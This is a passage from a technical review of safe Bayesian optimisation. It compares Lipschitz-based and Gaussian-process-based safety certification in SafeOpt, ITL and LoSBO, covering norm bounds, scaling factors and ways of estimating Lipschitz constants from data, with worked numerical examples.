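The stronger argument is that the GP learns from data. Suppose two exact measurements, both equal to 1, are taken at inputs 1.5 length scales apart, with a safety threshold of 0 and a norm bound of B = 2. These assumptions allow a maximum slope of 2 per length scale, so the Lipschitz lower bound from each measurement is −0.5 at the midpoint, and neither certifies it. The GP combines both measurements. It predicts 1.14 at the midpoint with a standard deviation of 0.37, which gives a lower bound of 0.39 and certifies the point. A function could dip below the threshold between the two inputs without exceeding the slope limit, but its norm would have to be greater than 2.

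SafeOpt can use this too, because it starts its cones from the GP's lower bound at every certified input, not just tested ones. On a continuous domain, it would close the gap from both sides in three rounds without another measurement. On a grid with points a quarter of a length scale apart, it would stop one step short of the midpoint, because the lower bound of 0.47 at the neighbouring input supports a step of only 0.235. Dropping the cone rule therefore helps on coarse grids and saves rounds elsewhere. Within a connected region where the GP's lower bound is above h, repeated cone steps on a continuous domain eventually certify the same inputs as the lower bound alone.

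The GP's ability to adapt to local smoothness is also limited. The usual kernels have the same length scale everywhere, and high scores on a plateau raise the prediction there but narrow the confidence interval no more than low scores would. If a user chooses a short length scale because they expect one steep region, progress will be slow on the plateau too, much as with a large L.

The two rules differ more when unsafe inputs lie between safe regions. If a cone from x certifies x′, it also certifies every input on the straight line between them, because those inputs are closer to x. No valid L could therefore take the search across the unsafe dip in the earlier example. The GP rule can certify an input on the far side without certifying those in between. *Transductive Active Learning* demonstrates this on a function with three safe bumps, two of which are known at the start. The kernel is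 built from a sine function, so a measurement on one bump gives information about the others. Within 100 tests, ITL found the third bump but SafeOpt did not.

The safety of the jump depends on the bumps resembling each other. If the real function lacked the third bump, a model with the same kernel would still predict it. A kernel that makes distant inputs informative about one another is a much stronger assumption than a limit on slope, and a user would need a good physical reason for it.

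### Comparisons with Lipschitz-based expansion

*Transductive Active Learning* compares the methods on three simulated problems. The first has one input and a grid of 500 points, and the hard part is expanding the safe set far enough to reach the maximum. The second has two inputs, 2,500 points and a round safe region, which the paper calls an island. In the third, the algorithm tunes four gains of a quadcopter, each between 0 and 20, to correct for unknown disturbances. The results are averages over 10 random repetitions for the first two problems and 25 for the third.

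One version of SafeOpt estimated L from the GP, and another used the true constant. Both converged significantly more slowly than ITL on the one-input problem and on the quadcopter, so a poor estimate of L was not the whole cause. The paper attributes the difference to the conservatism of using a global constant and to SafeOpt expanding in directions that can no longer contain the best input.

The experiment cannot separate these two causes, because ITL and SafeOpt differ both in how they certify inputs and in how they choose tests. The paper's results for the quadrotor variant of SafeOpt give a hint. This variant certifies inputs by the same rule as ITL, yet it failed on the one-input problem because its one-step expanders did not enlarge the safe set enough. Removing L was not sufficient there, so a good part of ITL's advantage must come from its choice of tests. ISE, which also works without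 L, did poorly on the island because it ignores the score.

ITL tested no unsafe input in these experiments, whereas a constrained method that weighs candidates by their probability of being safe did. But the one-input problem started from a GP whose bounds were known to suit the true function, so good results there are weak evidence of what happens when a user picks the wrong kernel.

### Why a valid L can still help

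Users who trust the GP's confidence bounds need not discard a Lipschitz bound that they also trust. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* combines the two in one rule, which certifies x if

l_t(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ h for some input z in the domain.

Here z may be any input, whereas in SafeOpt the supporting input must already belong to the safe set. The paper's lemma compares three sets:

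{ x : l_t(x) ≥ h } ⊆ { x : l_t(z) − L · d(x, z) ≥ h for some z } ⊆ { x : f(x) ≥ h }.

The first inclusion holds because z can be x itself, at distance zero. The second follows from the same chain of inequalities as SafeOpt's safety proof, so it needs both a valid L and valid confidence bounds.

The combined rule also lets the algorithm restrict its measurements to points that are certified only because of L, where the GP's own lower bound is still at or below the threshold. The paper proves that reducing uncertainty in this outer zone is enough for complete exploration, so the algorithm can ignore most of the interior. As L grows, the zone shrinks to the boundary of the set that the GP certifies alone. A very large L therefore only removes this benefit, whereas in SafeOpt it can prevent the search from leaving the seed.

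*Transductive Active Learning* acknowledges that a known Lipschitz constant could easily be added to ITL and would give it a strictly larger reachable set than SafeOpt's. It does not test this combination, because ITL already did better than SafeOpt without the constant.

The first inclusion needs no assumption about L, but the second fails if L is too small. The combined rule can then certify unsafe inputs even when every confidence bound is correct, which the GP rule alone cannot do. Adding L is worthwhile for a user who has independent evidence about the slope, but a user who has to guess L risks making a method unsafe when it was safe under its own assumptions.

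### What the kernel and B now have to carry

Without L, the kernel's length scale determines how far from a tested input the algorithm can certify safety. Doubling the length scale doubles that distance, just as halving L doubles the reach of a cone. The kernel also implies a slope limit, which shrinks as the length scale grows.

B affects the certified distance through the scaling factor β_t. In the example with one score of 2, setting β_t = 2 by hand gives a certified distance of 0.82 length scales. The calculated value for B = 2 is β_t = 5.7, which reduces the distance to 0.32 length scales. With B = 4 it falls to 0.23. The hand-set value therefore more than doubles the certified distance, but the theorem does not cover the extra distance.

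The quadrotor experiments show how researchers make such choices in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1, starting from a stable but poor controller with both gains at −0.4. They set the length scale to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to alter performance greatly. They set the prior standard deviation to 5 per cent of the initial controller's performance and the noise to 10 per cent, and fixed β_t at 2. They counted a controller as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than the initial one. In 30 flights the algorithm tested no unsafe gains and found a controller with a fast, smooth response.

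In a second experiment they tuned a nonlinear controller with the same length scale, which was conservative for the real vehicle. The search stopped expanding at the limits set by the safety constraints, while a search without those constraints eventually tested an unsafe setting.

These flights used real hardware that a bad setting could crash, and they are good evidence that an engineer who knows the machine can choose a workable kernel. They do not test the theorem, however, because the paper does not compute B for the quadrotor. It also describes a constant β_t as roughly limiting the chance of failure in each round, whereas the theorem limits it over the whole run.

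A bad choice is also hard to notice while the search is running. The formula for the standard deviation does not use the measured scores, so scores that vary far more than the kernel allows change the predictions but do not widen the intervals.

### Refitting the kernel during a run

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed all kernel parameters before the first flight, although the obvious remedy is to refit the kernel as data come in. Refitting typically means choosing the length scale under which the measured scores are most probable (maximum likelihood), which is a common way to build a GP from an existing data set. In Bayesian optimisation, however, the model is used to choose each new measurement, and they point out that the bounds of a refitted GP are then not guaranteed to contain the true function.

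Refitting the length scale can lead the algorithm to certify the entire domain D after two tests. Suppose it has tested two inputs near the seed and both scored 1, with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0. Two equal scores are most probable under a constant function, so the likelihood keeps rising as the length scale grows. As the length scale tends to infinity, the model's prediction approaches 0.995 at every input in D, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With β_t = 2, the lower bound is then 0.85 everywhere, which is above the threshold.

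Safe search makes this error more likely because the first tests lie close together, as they did on the quadrotor, and all of them lie where the algorithm already considers the function safe. If performance is flat around the seed and drops sharply further out, the early data come from the flat part and support a long length scale. The algorithm then uses that length scale to certify inputs beyond the drop as safe. The user can impose a maximum length scale, but safety then depends on that maximum, which has to come from a source other than the data.

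Refitting can also shorten the length scale, and a user might allow only such changes. This would make the model more conservative after surprising scores, but it would not help against a steep region that the algorithm has not yet measured.

### What newer methods assume

Recent work has concentrated on B because methods without L depend heavily on it. Even the tighter error bound of Teutsch and colleagues requires B. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) call a tight bound on the norm notoriously difficult to obtain, and they use neither B nor L.

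Their method assumes instead that the user can generate random functions that behave like the unknown one. The user picks a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their coefficients. In each round the algorithm draws many such functions, adjusts each to agree with the measurements after allowing for simulated noise, and takes the lowest and highest values at every input as l_t and u_t. A theorem from the theory of random sampling gives a number of functions that is enough. It is about 4,700 per round for a grid of 100 inputs, a single unknown function, a 5 per cent chance that the function leaves the bounds and 99 per cent confidence in the sample. A second version of the theorem in the same paper can give tighter bounds.

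The basis functions can include jumps, which violate any Lipschitz bound and which the usual kernels model poorly. Tokmak and colleagues used the method to tune a controller for a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. In 20 rounds on the real device, they found a much better controller than the initial one, with no safety violation.

The assumption now lies in the choice of distribution. The theorem requires that, given the measurements, the true function and the generated ones come from the same distribution. The paper states that this is a modelling choice, and that its way of adjusting the functions to the data generally differs from exact Bayesian conditioning. Its guarantee also averages over the functions the user considers possible, whereas SafeOpt's holds for each single function whose norm is at most B. If the generated functions are all smoother than the real system,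 the bounds will be too narrow, and drawing more functions from the same distribution will not correct the error.

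## The view that safety should rest on the Lipschitz bound alone

The quadrotor version of SafeOpt leaves out L and relies on the GP for safety. Fiedler and colleagues propose the reverse in LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), which certifies an input only if L and a limit on the measurement error guarantee that it is safe. The GP only helps choose which certified input to test next. They took the GP out of the safety decision because implementations of SafeOpt do not use valid confidence bounds, and because nobody knows how to obtain B, which valid bounds require.

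### Scaling factors set by hand

None of the SafeOpt implementations known to Fiedler and colleagues computes β_t from the theory. Researchers set it to 2 in the quadrotor experiments, to 3 in two later papers on robot control and to 4 in a more recent one. In other areas of engineering, a user could adjust such a constant after seeing failures, but a user who must avoid every failure cannot, because finding out that 2 is too small takes at least one unsafe test.

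To see how often a multiplier of 2 fails, they generated 100 functions on the interval from 0 to 1, each with a norm of 10 under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel and noise variance, and checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, some part of the function fell outside these bounds in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation of this count was 3,882, larger than the average, so the failures must have been very uneven, with some functions leaving the bounds in most data sets and many others almost never doing so.

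A function can leave the bounds somewhere without causing an unsafe test, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. On one function generated in the same way, SafeOpt with β_t = 2 tested at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. Their Real-β-SafeOpt, which calculates β_t from Abbasi-Yadkori's formula, tested no unsafe inputs in 10,000 runs with the correct B of 10.

They picked this function because it produced many violations. They argue that a safety guarantee has to hold for every function that meets the assumptions, so one bad function refutes it. That is right, but 28.6 per cent is not an estimate of how often a typical user would see a failure. The average over all 100 functions in their main comparison was 3.95 per cent.

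### Why nobody can supply B

Calculating β_t helps only if B is valid. With B set to 2.5 on the same function, Real-β-SafeOpt made an unsafe test in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, although δ = 0.01 allows about 100.

A cautious user might choose a very large B and accept an overly conservative search, but it is unclear what counts as very large. An engineer can name a temperature that an oven will certainly never reach, but has no similar intuition for the size of a norm.

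In the preprint of their paper, Fiedler and colleagues review several ways of expressing the norm. One uses the function's values at finitely many inputs, but it needs exact values and in general yields only lower bounds on the norm. Another, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, splits the function into waves and adds up their energy, weighting short waves more heavily. These expressions help explain what the norm measures, but the researchers know of no practical case in which anyone has used them to derive an upper bound on the norm from realistic prior knowledge.

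The wave description also shows why intuition about steepness is of little use in choosing B. Take a long, even ripple whose wavelength is two length scales of a squared exponential kernel. Halving the wavelength at the same height doubles the steepest slope but multiplies the norm by about 1,600. An engineer who confused these two wavelengths would therefore be far more wrong about B than about L.

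A wrong length scale can even mean that no norm bound B is valid. For example, a function that sums a few copies of a squared exponential kernel has no finite norm under the same kernel with a length scale 1.5 times as long. Most other learning methods avoid this difficulty. The theory of support vector machines, for example, requires a finite norm, but the user never has to enter its value.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) make the argument more strongly to control engineers. They hold that established engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a reliable bound on the norm, and that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot ensure safety in practice while they depend on such a bound.

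### Whether a slope limit is easier to judge

One can ask an expert about L in the units of the machine, for example whether changing a gain by 0.1 can lower the score by more than 0.4 points. The noise bound E, the largest error in a single reading, is just as concrete. Fiedler and colleagues add that control engineers have long worked with such limits. In set membership identification, engineers use a slope limit and a noise limit to compute the range of values that an unknown function can take. L also does not depend on the kernel, so a badly chosen length scale cannot make it invalid.

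This is a convincing case that experts can understand L better than B, but whether they know its value depends on what the score is. In the cart example of Stenger and colleagues, the cost is the average, over a 30-second run, of the absolute value of a weighted sum of the system's states plus the absolute control effort. An engineer may know how fast the cart can accelerate without knowing how steeply this average changes with the fourth gain. Stenger and colleagues also deliberately leave out the equations of motion, because the optimisation doesn't need them. That is one of the attractions of Bayesian optimisation, but a user without these equations has less to derive L from.

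The claim in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that L is no easier to estimate than the norm need not contradict this, since someone who knows the machine may be able to give a limit for a quantity that is hard to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues concede that users rarely know the exact Lipschitz constant and that a very conservative L slows the search, which they consider unavoidable with any numerical assumption of this kind. They leave practitioners to decide, case by case, whether a slope limit is reliable enough.

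### The LoSBO rule and its proof

LoSBO changes one line of SafeOpt. After a measurement y_{t−1} at the input x_{t−1}, the new safe set is

S_t = S_{t−1} ∪ { x in D : y_{t−1} − E − L · d(x_{t−1}, x) ≥ h }.

This is the cone step from the introductory example, where a reading of 5 with a possible error of 0.4 certified every gain within 0.4 units. The certified distance varies with the measurement error. If the true score is 5, the reading can be anything from 4.6 to 5.4, and the certified distance ranges from 0.3 to 0.5. An exact measurement would justify a distance of 0.5, so an error of up to 0.4 never makes the algorithm step too far.

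The guarantee needs three premises: L is valid, no measurement error exceeds E, and every seed is safe. Suppose that a reading y at an input x′ led the algorithm to certify x. Then

h ≤ y − E − L · d(x′, x), by the certification rule,

y − E − L · d(x′, x) ≤ f(x′) − L · d(x′, x), because y exceeds f(x′) by at most E,

f(x′) − L · d(x′, x) ≤ f(x), because L is valid.

Together these lines give f(x) ≥ h. LoSBO tests only seeds and certified inputs, so every test is safe.

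LoSBO's safety guarantee is deterministic. If its premises hold, the algorithm makes no unsafe test in a run of any length, whereas SafeOpt accepts a failure probability of δ. SafeOpt's Theorem 1 assumes the same premises and others, so a user who can meet its conditions also meets those for LoSBO's stronger guarantee. The quadrotor version needs no L, so a user who chooses LoSBO over it replaces one assumption with another.

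Fiedler and colleagues point out that the proof also works when the noise limit varies between inputs and over time, and when L · d is replaced by any continuous, strictly increasing function of distance that starts at zero and limits how far the score can fall. Replacing L · d in this way allows for score functions that are infinitely steep at a point, as the square root is at zero.

The rule never reaches an unsafe input if every unsafe input lies farther than (f(x′) − h)/L from each safe input x′. This condition can hold even if the slope limit does not hold everywhere, because it does not matter how steeply the score falls once it is below the threshold. The expert can therefore judge something simpler than the slope limit, which is how far one must move from a setting with a given safety margin before the margin is used up. A sudden drop from a score well above the threshold to an unsafe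 one would still break the guarantee.

### What the GP does in LoSBO

LoSBO still fits a GP and uses its confidence bounds to choose each test, as SafeOpt does. If the GP is wrong, the algorithm may choose uninformative tests or recommend a poor setting, but it chooses only from safe inputs. The function need not have a finite norm under the kernel, and β_t becomes an ordinary tuning parameter that the user may change during the run. Fiedler and colleagues use β_t = 2 in their experiments, the same constant they criticise in SafeOpt.

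Refitting the kernel also no longer affects safety. If two equal scores near the seed led to an extremely long length scale, as in the earlier example, LoSBO's safe set would not change. The model's uncertainty would be far too low almost everywhere, and the algorithm would choose its next tests badly until new readings corrected the model.

The separation also allows a search without a grid. SafeOpt and LoSBO need a finite list of inputs to find expanders, which makes them impractical with more than about three input variables. Fiedler and colleagues' second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, does not use expanders. Apart from the seeds, LoSBO's safe set consists of one ball around each tested input whose reading y was high enough, with radius (y − E − h)/L. LoS-GP-UCB uses standard gradient methods to find the input with the highest upper confidence bound in each ball, then tests the best of these.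 The same proof covers it. In simulations with one input variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a calculated β_t. The researchers also ran it on functions of two, six and ten variables, but compared it only with random search there.

### What LoSBO gives up

Many noise models put no upper limit on the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the user sets E to two standard deviations, about 2.3 per cent of readings are too high by more than E. In a run of 20 tests, the chance of at least one such reading is 37 per cent, and the cone from that reading starts above the true score. Setting E to 3.3 standard deviations brings the chance below 1 per cent, but the guarantee is then probabilistic again and covers only the planned number of tests. The larger E also makes every step shorter.

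The rule also cannot average repeated measurements. If LoSBO tests an input ten times, only the highest reading matters for certification. How far the resulting lower limit falls below the true score depends on the noise. When errors are spread evenly between −E and E, the highest of n readings minus E is on average 2E/(n + 1) below the true score, so nine readings reduce the gap to a fifth of E. But suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the user has cautiously set E = 0.5. The highest of ten readings is then about 0.15 above the true score, so the lower limit is still about 0.35 too low. The average of the ten readings would typically be within 0.03 of the true score.

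In LoSBO, readings at different inputs also do not combine to give a tighter bound. In the earlier example with two exact measurements 1.5 length scales apart, the GP certified the midpoint as safe without another test. LoSBO's cones start only from tested inputs, so it has to test inputs in between before it can certify the midpoint.

The largest theoretical loss is the guarantee of exploration. SafeOpt's proof relies on repeated tests raising the lower confidence bound until it certifies the next input as safe. LoSBO does not use that bound to certify inputs, so the proof no longer applies.

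A small example shows how the search can get stuck. Let h = 0 and L = 5 on a grid with a spacing of 0.05. The input at the edge of the safe set has a true score of 0.4, readings can be off by up to 0.2, and the user has set E to twice that, 0.4. The next input is safe, because its score is at least 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. SafeOpt can certify it once repeated measurements raise the lower bound at the edge to 0.25. LoSBO needs a single reading of 0.25 + E = 0.65, but the highest possible reading is 0.6. It will therefore never certify the next input, although the edge input still qualifies as an expander and may be tested again.

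With E = 0.2, a reading of 0.45 would be enough, and if errors are spread evenly, 37.5 per cent of readings are at least that high. But every reading, high or low, narrows the GP's interval, so the algorithm may start sampling other inputs before it gets a high enough reading.

Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, although they found none in their experiments. They leave an exploration guarantee to future work and suggest that users can adjust β_t if the search stalls, but no value of β_t would help in the example with E = 0.4.

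### The simulations

The main comparison tests each setting 10,000 times on each of 100 functions with a norm of 10, for a total of a million runs per setting. The safety threshold lies 0.2 standard deviations below each function's mean, which makes part of the domain unsafe. Final performance is the true score of the recommended input, scaled so that 0 per cent is the threshold and 100 per cent is the best score in the whole domain.

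| Setting | Runs not started (%) | Runs with a violation, average (%) | Runs with a violation, worst function (%) | Final performance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β_t = 2 | 1.93 | 3.95 | 28.62 | 88.75 |
| SafeOpt, β_t calculated with B = 2.5 | 3.16 | 0.859 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| SafeOpt, β_t calculated with B = 10 (correct) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| SafeOpt, β_t calculated with B = 20 | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
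| LoSBO, β_t = 2 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

Fiedler and colleagues do not define "not started", but it presumably means that the safe set never grew beyond the initial inputs. If so, SafeOpt never expanded the safe set in almost a third of the runs with the correct B, and in more than two thirds of the runs with B set to twice the correct value. Setting β_t = 2 avoids this problem but allows safety violations.

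With B = 2.5, the average violation rate of 0.859 per cent is below the 1 per cent that δ allows. The underestimated B is still a problem because the guarantee applies to each function separately, and on the worst function violations occurred at more than 13 times the permitted rate.

The performance column understates the differences in exploration, because a run can score fairly well without leaving its seed. With B = 20, the runs that never left their seed must have averaged at least 66 per cent to produce the reported mean, even if every other run reached 100 per cent. In the general setup, the seed also lies in the same safe interval as the best input, so no run had to cross an unsafe dip to reach it.

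LoSBO also beat SafeOpt run with the correct B in the researchers' other well-specified comparisons, including one with functions from a rougher Matérn kernel. They attribute its lead to the optimistic β_t = 2, which speeds up the search without affecting safety. The noise settings may also explain part of the lead. According to the appendix, measurement errors in the comparisons with LoSBO were at most 0.01, and the assumed noise variance λ was 0.01. After one test at the seed, the calculated β_t is then about 10.4 and the standard deviation there is 0.10, so SafeOpt's lower bound lies about 1.03 below the prediction, while LoSBO subtracts only 0.02 from the reading.

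Part of this difference comes from λ. Uniformly distributed errors of up to 0.01 have a variance about 300 times smaller than the assumed variance. With λ = 0.0001, the same formula would put SafeOpt's lower bound only 0.14 below the prediction, so a better-tuned SafeOpt would probably have started more often. The result is still good evidence that valid GP bounds can be very conservative after few tests, but the size of LoSBO's lead depends on these settings.

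The table may also combine different setups. The 28.62 and 13.38 per cent figures are for the single function described earlier, for which the appendix specifies normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Such noise is unbounded, so LoSBO's theorem would not cover it.

### A length scale four times too long

The researchers also gave the algorithms a wrong kernel. In one experiment, the GP used a Matérn kernel with four times the length scale of the kernel that had generated the functions. SafeOpt with a calculated β_t then tested unsafe inputs, while LoSBO's guarantee was unaffected. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, which the paper uses elsewhere, a function's norm can be up to eight times as large under the longer length scale, so a B of 10 that was correct for the original kernel can be far too small.

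The reported violation rates contradict each other. The text gives violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but only 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43 per cent, for the worst function. An average over functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst one, so at least one figure is wrong or refers to something else. Both appear in the 2024 preprint and in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The conclusion holds with either figure, because at least one function had violations in 9.43 per cent of runs if the second is correct, or in 12.57 per cent or more if the first is, and both rates are far above the permitted 1 per cent.

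A length scale five times too short hurt both algorithms' performance more than the long one did. With the correct length scale, using a squared exponential kernel for functions from a Matérn kernel made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

### Where the simulated L came from

In all these tests, the researchers computed L from the true function by taking its largest slope on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent to allow for the gaps between grid points. They tested values of β_t and B that were too small and a length scale that was too long, but never an L or an E that was too small. Given a valid L and E, LoSBO's zero violations follow from the proof, so they are not evidence of what happens when a user guesses L.

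In the comparisons with LoSBO, the researchers also set E to twice the largest possible error, to avoid false alarms. A safe input near the edge of the safe set can give a reading below h, which may lead an operator to trigger an emergency stop. With the doubled E, every newly certified input has a true score above h by at least the real noise limit, so its reading cannot fall below h. This meets the stricter constraint on noisy readings that Stenger and colleagues use, but the added safety margin could hide the effect of a slightly underestimated L.

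In practice, users do not know the true function, so they cannot compute L from its slope. Fiedler and colleagues suggest obtaining L from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations. They also mention ongoing work on a car's tracking controller and on several constraints. They reject estimating L from measurements in applications where no failure is acceptable, because those measurements would themselves have to be safe.

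## The view that the bound can be learned from data

Fiedler and colleagues ruled out estimating L from measurements for applications where no failure is acceptable. Researchers in global optimisation and control have developed several ways to estimate a Lipschitz constant from data. If one of them worked during a safe search, users would no longer have to guess L. Some of these estimators provably converge to the true constant L\*, but the proofs assume measurements from the whole domain, including the parts that a safe search must avoid.

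### The largest observed slope

The simplest estimator computes the slope between every pair of tested inputs and takes the largest. For tests without noise, this gives

L̂_t = max over all pairs i ≠ j of |f(x_i) − f(x_j)| / d(x_i, x_j).

The estimate never decreases as tests accumulate, and it can never exceed L\*. Dividing the Lipschitz inequality for L\* by the distance shows that each slope is at most L\*, so the largest slope, which is the estimate, is also at most L\*. The estimate equals L\* only if some tested pair has the steepest slope. SafeOpt, however, needs a number that is at least L\*. Ahmed, Vaswani and Schmidt (2018), in *Combining Bayesian Optimization and Lipschitz Optimization*, warn that the largest slope may be far too small, and that testing on a grid does not solve this, because choosing a fine enough grid requires knowing the constant.

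A common remedy, associated with the mathematician Strongin, is to multiply the largest observed slope by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 2 gives a valid L if the largest observed slope is at least half the true maximum, but the user cannot tell whether it is. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) rejects such multiples as provably unreliable. They can fail, for example, when all scores so far are equal, because the largest observed slope is then zero and so is every multiple of it.

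Rounding up the largest observed slope gives a better guarantee. The user fixes an increasing list of candidates, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, and takes the smallest one at or above that slope. If L\* is 5, the estimate becomes 8, and therefore valid, once the tests reveal a slope above 4. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that this estimate becomes valid after finitely many tests if the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly at random from the whole domain.

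In the SafeOpt example, with its plateau and unsafe dip, there is a 90 per cent chance that five random inputs between 0 and 1 will include two on the same sloping stretch, which would be enough to determine the Lipschitz constant exactly. But there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five is unsafe.

### Correcting for noise

With noisy readings, the largest slope can be far too high. If each error can be as large as E, two readings of the same true score can differ by 2E, and dividing by a short distance turns this into a steep apparent slope. The usual correction subtracts the largest difference that noise alone could cause:

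L̂_t = max{ 0, max over all pairs i ≠ j of (|y_i − y_j| − 2E) / d(x_i, x_j) }.

The corrected estimate is again never above L\*, because |y_i − y_j| is at most L\* · d(x_i, x_j) + 2E. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) extends the formula to inputs that are also uncertain by adding twice the largest input error to the distance.

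An algorithm can update the estimate after each test without going through all the old pairs again. It compares the new reading with the earlier ones and raises the estimate if it finds a steeper corrected slope:

L̂_t = max{ L̂_{t−1}, max over i < t of (|y_t − y_i| − 2E) / d(x_t, x_i) }.

LACKI (Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference), a method by Calliess and colleagues, learns the constant from data and uses it to predict an unknown function. Each reading gives an upper and a lower cone. At any input, the method predicts the value halfway between the lowest upper cone and the highest lower cone. "Lazily" means that the method changes the constant only when the data contradict it.

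Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *Lipschitz Interpolation*, prove that LACKI is consistent when the noise is random and bounded, meaning that its predictions approach the true function as the data accumulate. Calliess and colleagues had shown this only for data without noise. The proof assumes that the distance from any input in the domain to the nearest tested input shrinks to zero. Consistency gives little assurance of safety, since predictions can become accurate in the long run even if the estimated constant is too small during the first 20 tests.

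Huang and colleagues also assume that the noise bound is tight, so that errors arbitrarily close to E do occur. If they don't, the estimate can stay below L\* even with unlimited data. Suppose the real errors in the example are at most 0.1, but a cautious user enters E = 0.2. A pair at distance d on a slope of 5 then gives a corrected slope of at most 5 − 0.2/d. The longest sloping stretch is 0.4 units, so the estimate never exceeds 4.5. A larger E makes the search safer in LoSBO by shortening the steps, but in the estimator it lowers L̂, which can make the search less safe. If E is too small, the estimate grows without limit as tested inputs get closer together.

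Least-squares regression avoids the need for a tight noise bound. It fits a line or plane to many readings, so errors that average to zero partly cancel. Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, use it in the LCLS algorithm and prove that the algorithm's estimate converges to the true constant under general noise assumptions. LCLS also needs less computation than earlier estimators with such a proof. The paper also derives lower bounds on the number of measurements that any method needs, for data with and without noise.

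Jin and colleagues offer a different guarantee for the corrected slope, based on a standard result from learning theory. If the number of random sample points is at least

N = (1/ε) · ln(1/δ),

then with probability above 1 − δ, fewer than a fraction ε of new points from the same distribution will violate the estimated slope limit. For ε = δ = 0.01, 461 points are enough. Jin and colleagues conclude that the estimate is close to L\* with high probability, but this does not follow. The result limits how often violations occur and not how large they are, so the remaining 1 per cent could be steeper by any factor. It also applies only to new points from the sampling distribution, whereas a safe search uses L to judge inputs outside the region that it has sampled.

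### Extrapolating beyond the steepest observation

A third group of estimators estimates how far L\* lies above the steepest observed slope. If the slopes between random pairs of points were spread evenly between 0 and L\*, the largest of nine independent slopes would be 0.9 L\* on average, and multiplying it by 10/9 would correct the average shortfall. Real slopes are not spread evenly, so the estimator must also estimate the shape of their distribution near its upper end.

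Wood and Zhang do this with a result about extreme values. They draw a batch of random pairs and record the steepest slope in it, then repeat this for many batches. To these maxima they fit a reverse Weibull distribution, under which the probability that a batch maximum is at most s is

exp( −((u − s)/v)^w ) for s below u, and 1 for s at or above u.

Here v sets the width of the distribution and w its shape. The parameter u is the highest value that a maximum can take, and its fitted value is the estimate of L\*. The method fits this distribution because the maxima of large batches approximately follow it if the individual slopes have a finite upper limit and become rarer in a sufficiently regular way near that limit. The fit therefore needs a good sample of slopes near the limit. The estimate also has statistical error, so it can fall above or below L\*.

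Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid choosing a family of distributions. They want to design a safe first controller from records of earlier experiments, before any new learning begins. They compute the slopes ℓ_1, …, ℓ_n from pairs of data points and estimate how common each slope is with

p̂(ℓ) = (1/(n·b)) · Σ_r K( (ℓ − ℓ_r)/b ).

The function p̂ is a kernel density estimate, which places a bump of shape K and width b on each observed slope and adds up the bumps. (K is also called a kernel, but it is unrelated to the kernel of a GP.) The estimate of L\* is the largest ℓ at which p̂(ℓ) is at least a small number β. Because each bump spreads to both sides of its slope, this estimate can lie above the largest observed slope, and lowering β raises it further.

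They tested the method on five functions with known constants, using 100 or 500 data points and β = 0.01 or 0.0001, with 100 runs for each combination. They report that the estimate was above the true constant in every run. For one function with a constant of 8.378, the average estimate was 8.97 with 100 points and β = 0.01, and 8.51 with 500 points. For another function with a constant of 1, the average estimate with 500 points was half a per cent too high.

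However, Chakrabarty and colleagues have no proof that the estimate is always too high. Their theorem concerns the steepest observed slope, which is never above L\*. It applies to functions with continuous second derivatives and to n random inputs spread uniformly over the domain. For d input variables and any sufficiently small δ, some pair has a slope of at least

(1 − δ) · L\* − C·δ

with probability at least 1 − 3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2d−1)). Their proof makes C depend on how strongly the function curves, which the user does not know, and κ depends on the number of input variables.

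Because of the exponent, halving δ doubles the number of points that the theorem requires when there is one input variable, but multiplies it by 128 for a controller with four gains. To observe a steep slope in the worst case, two of the random points must fall close to the steepest place, on opposite sides of it and almost in line with the direction of steepest change. Such pairs are rare when there are several variables.

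Extrapolation cannot correct for a steep region that the sample misses. Suppose the slope is at most 1 in 99 per cent of the domain but reaches 20 in the rest. A sample of 100 random inputs has a 37 per cent chance of missing the steep region. The largest observed slope would then be near 1, and both the Weibull fit and the density estimate would put the maximum slope near 1.

The theorem also assumes that the constant on the convex hull of the data points equals the constant everywhere. With one input variable, the convex hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest tested input. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the example of 1.5 times the sine function, which is steepest at 0, so any data set with points on both sides of 0 satisfies the assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for records of past experiments that covered all operating conditions. But a safe search has to certify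 inputs outside the hull of its data, and it would have to assume that the function is no steeper there than inside the hull.

### Why finite data give no upper limit

Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, observes that no upper confidence limit on L\* exists unless one has sampled every input. Such a limit would be a number that is at least L\* with a probability of, say, 95 per cent, and a user might accept an imprecise estimate that came with one. Sampling only some inputs is not enough because L\* is the steepest slope over the whole domain, and any untested gap may contain a steeper slope than those observed.

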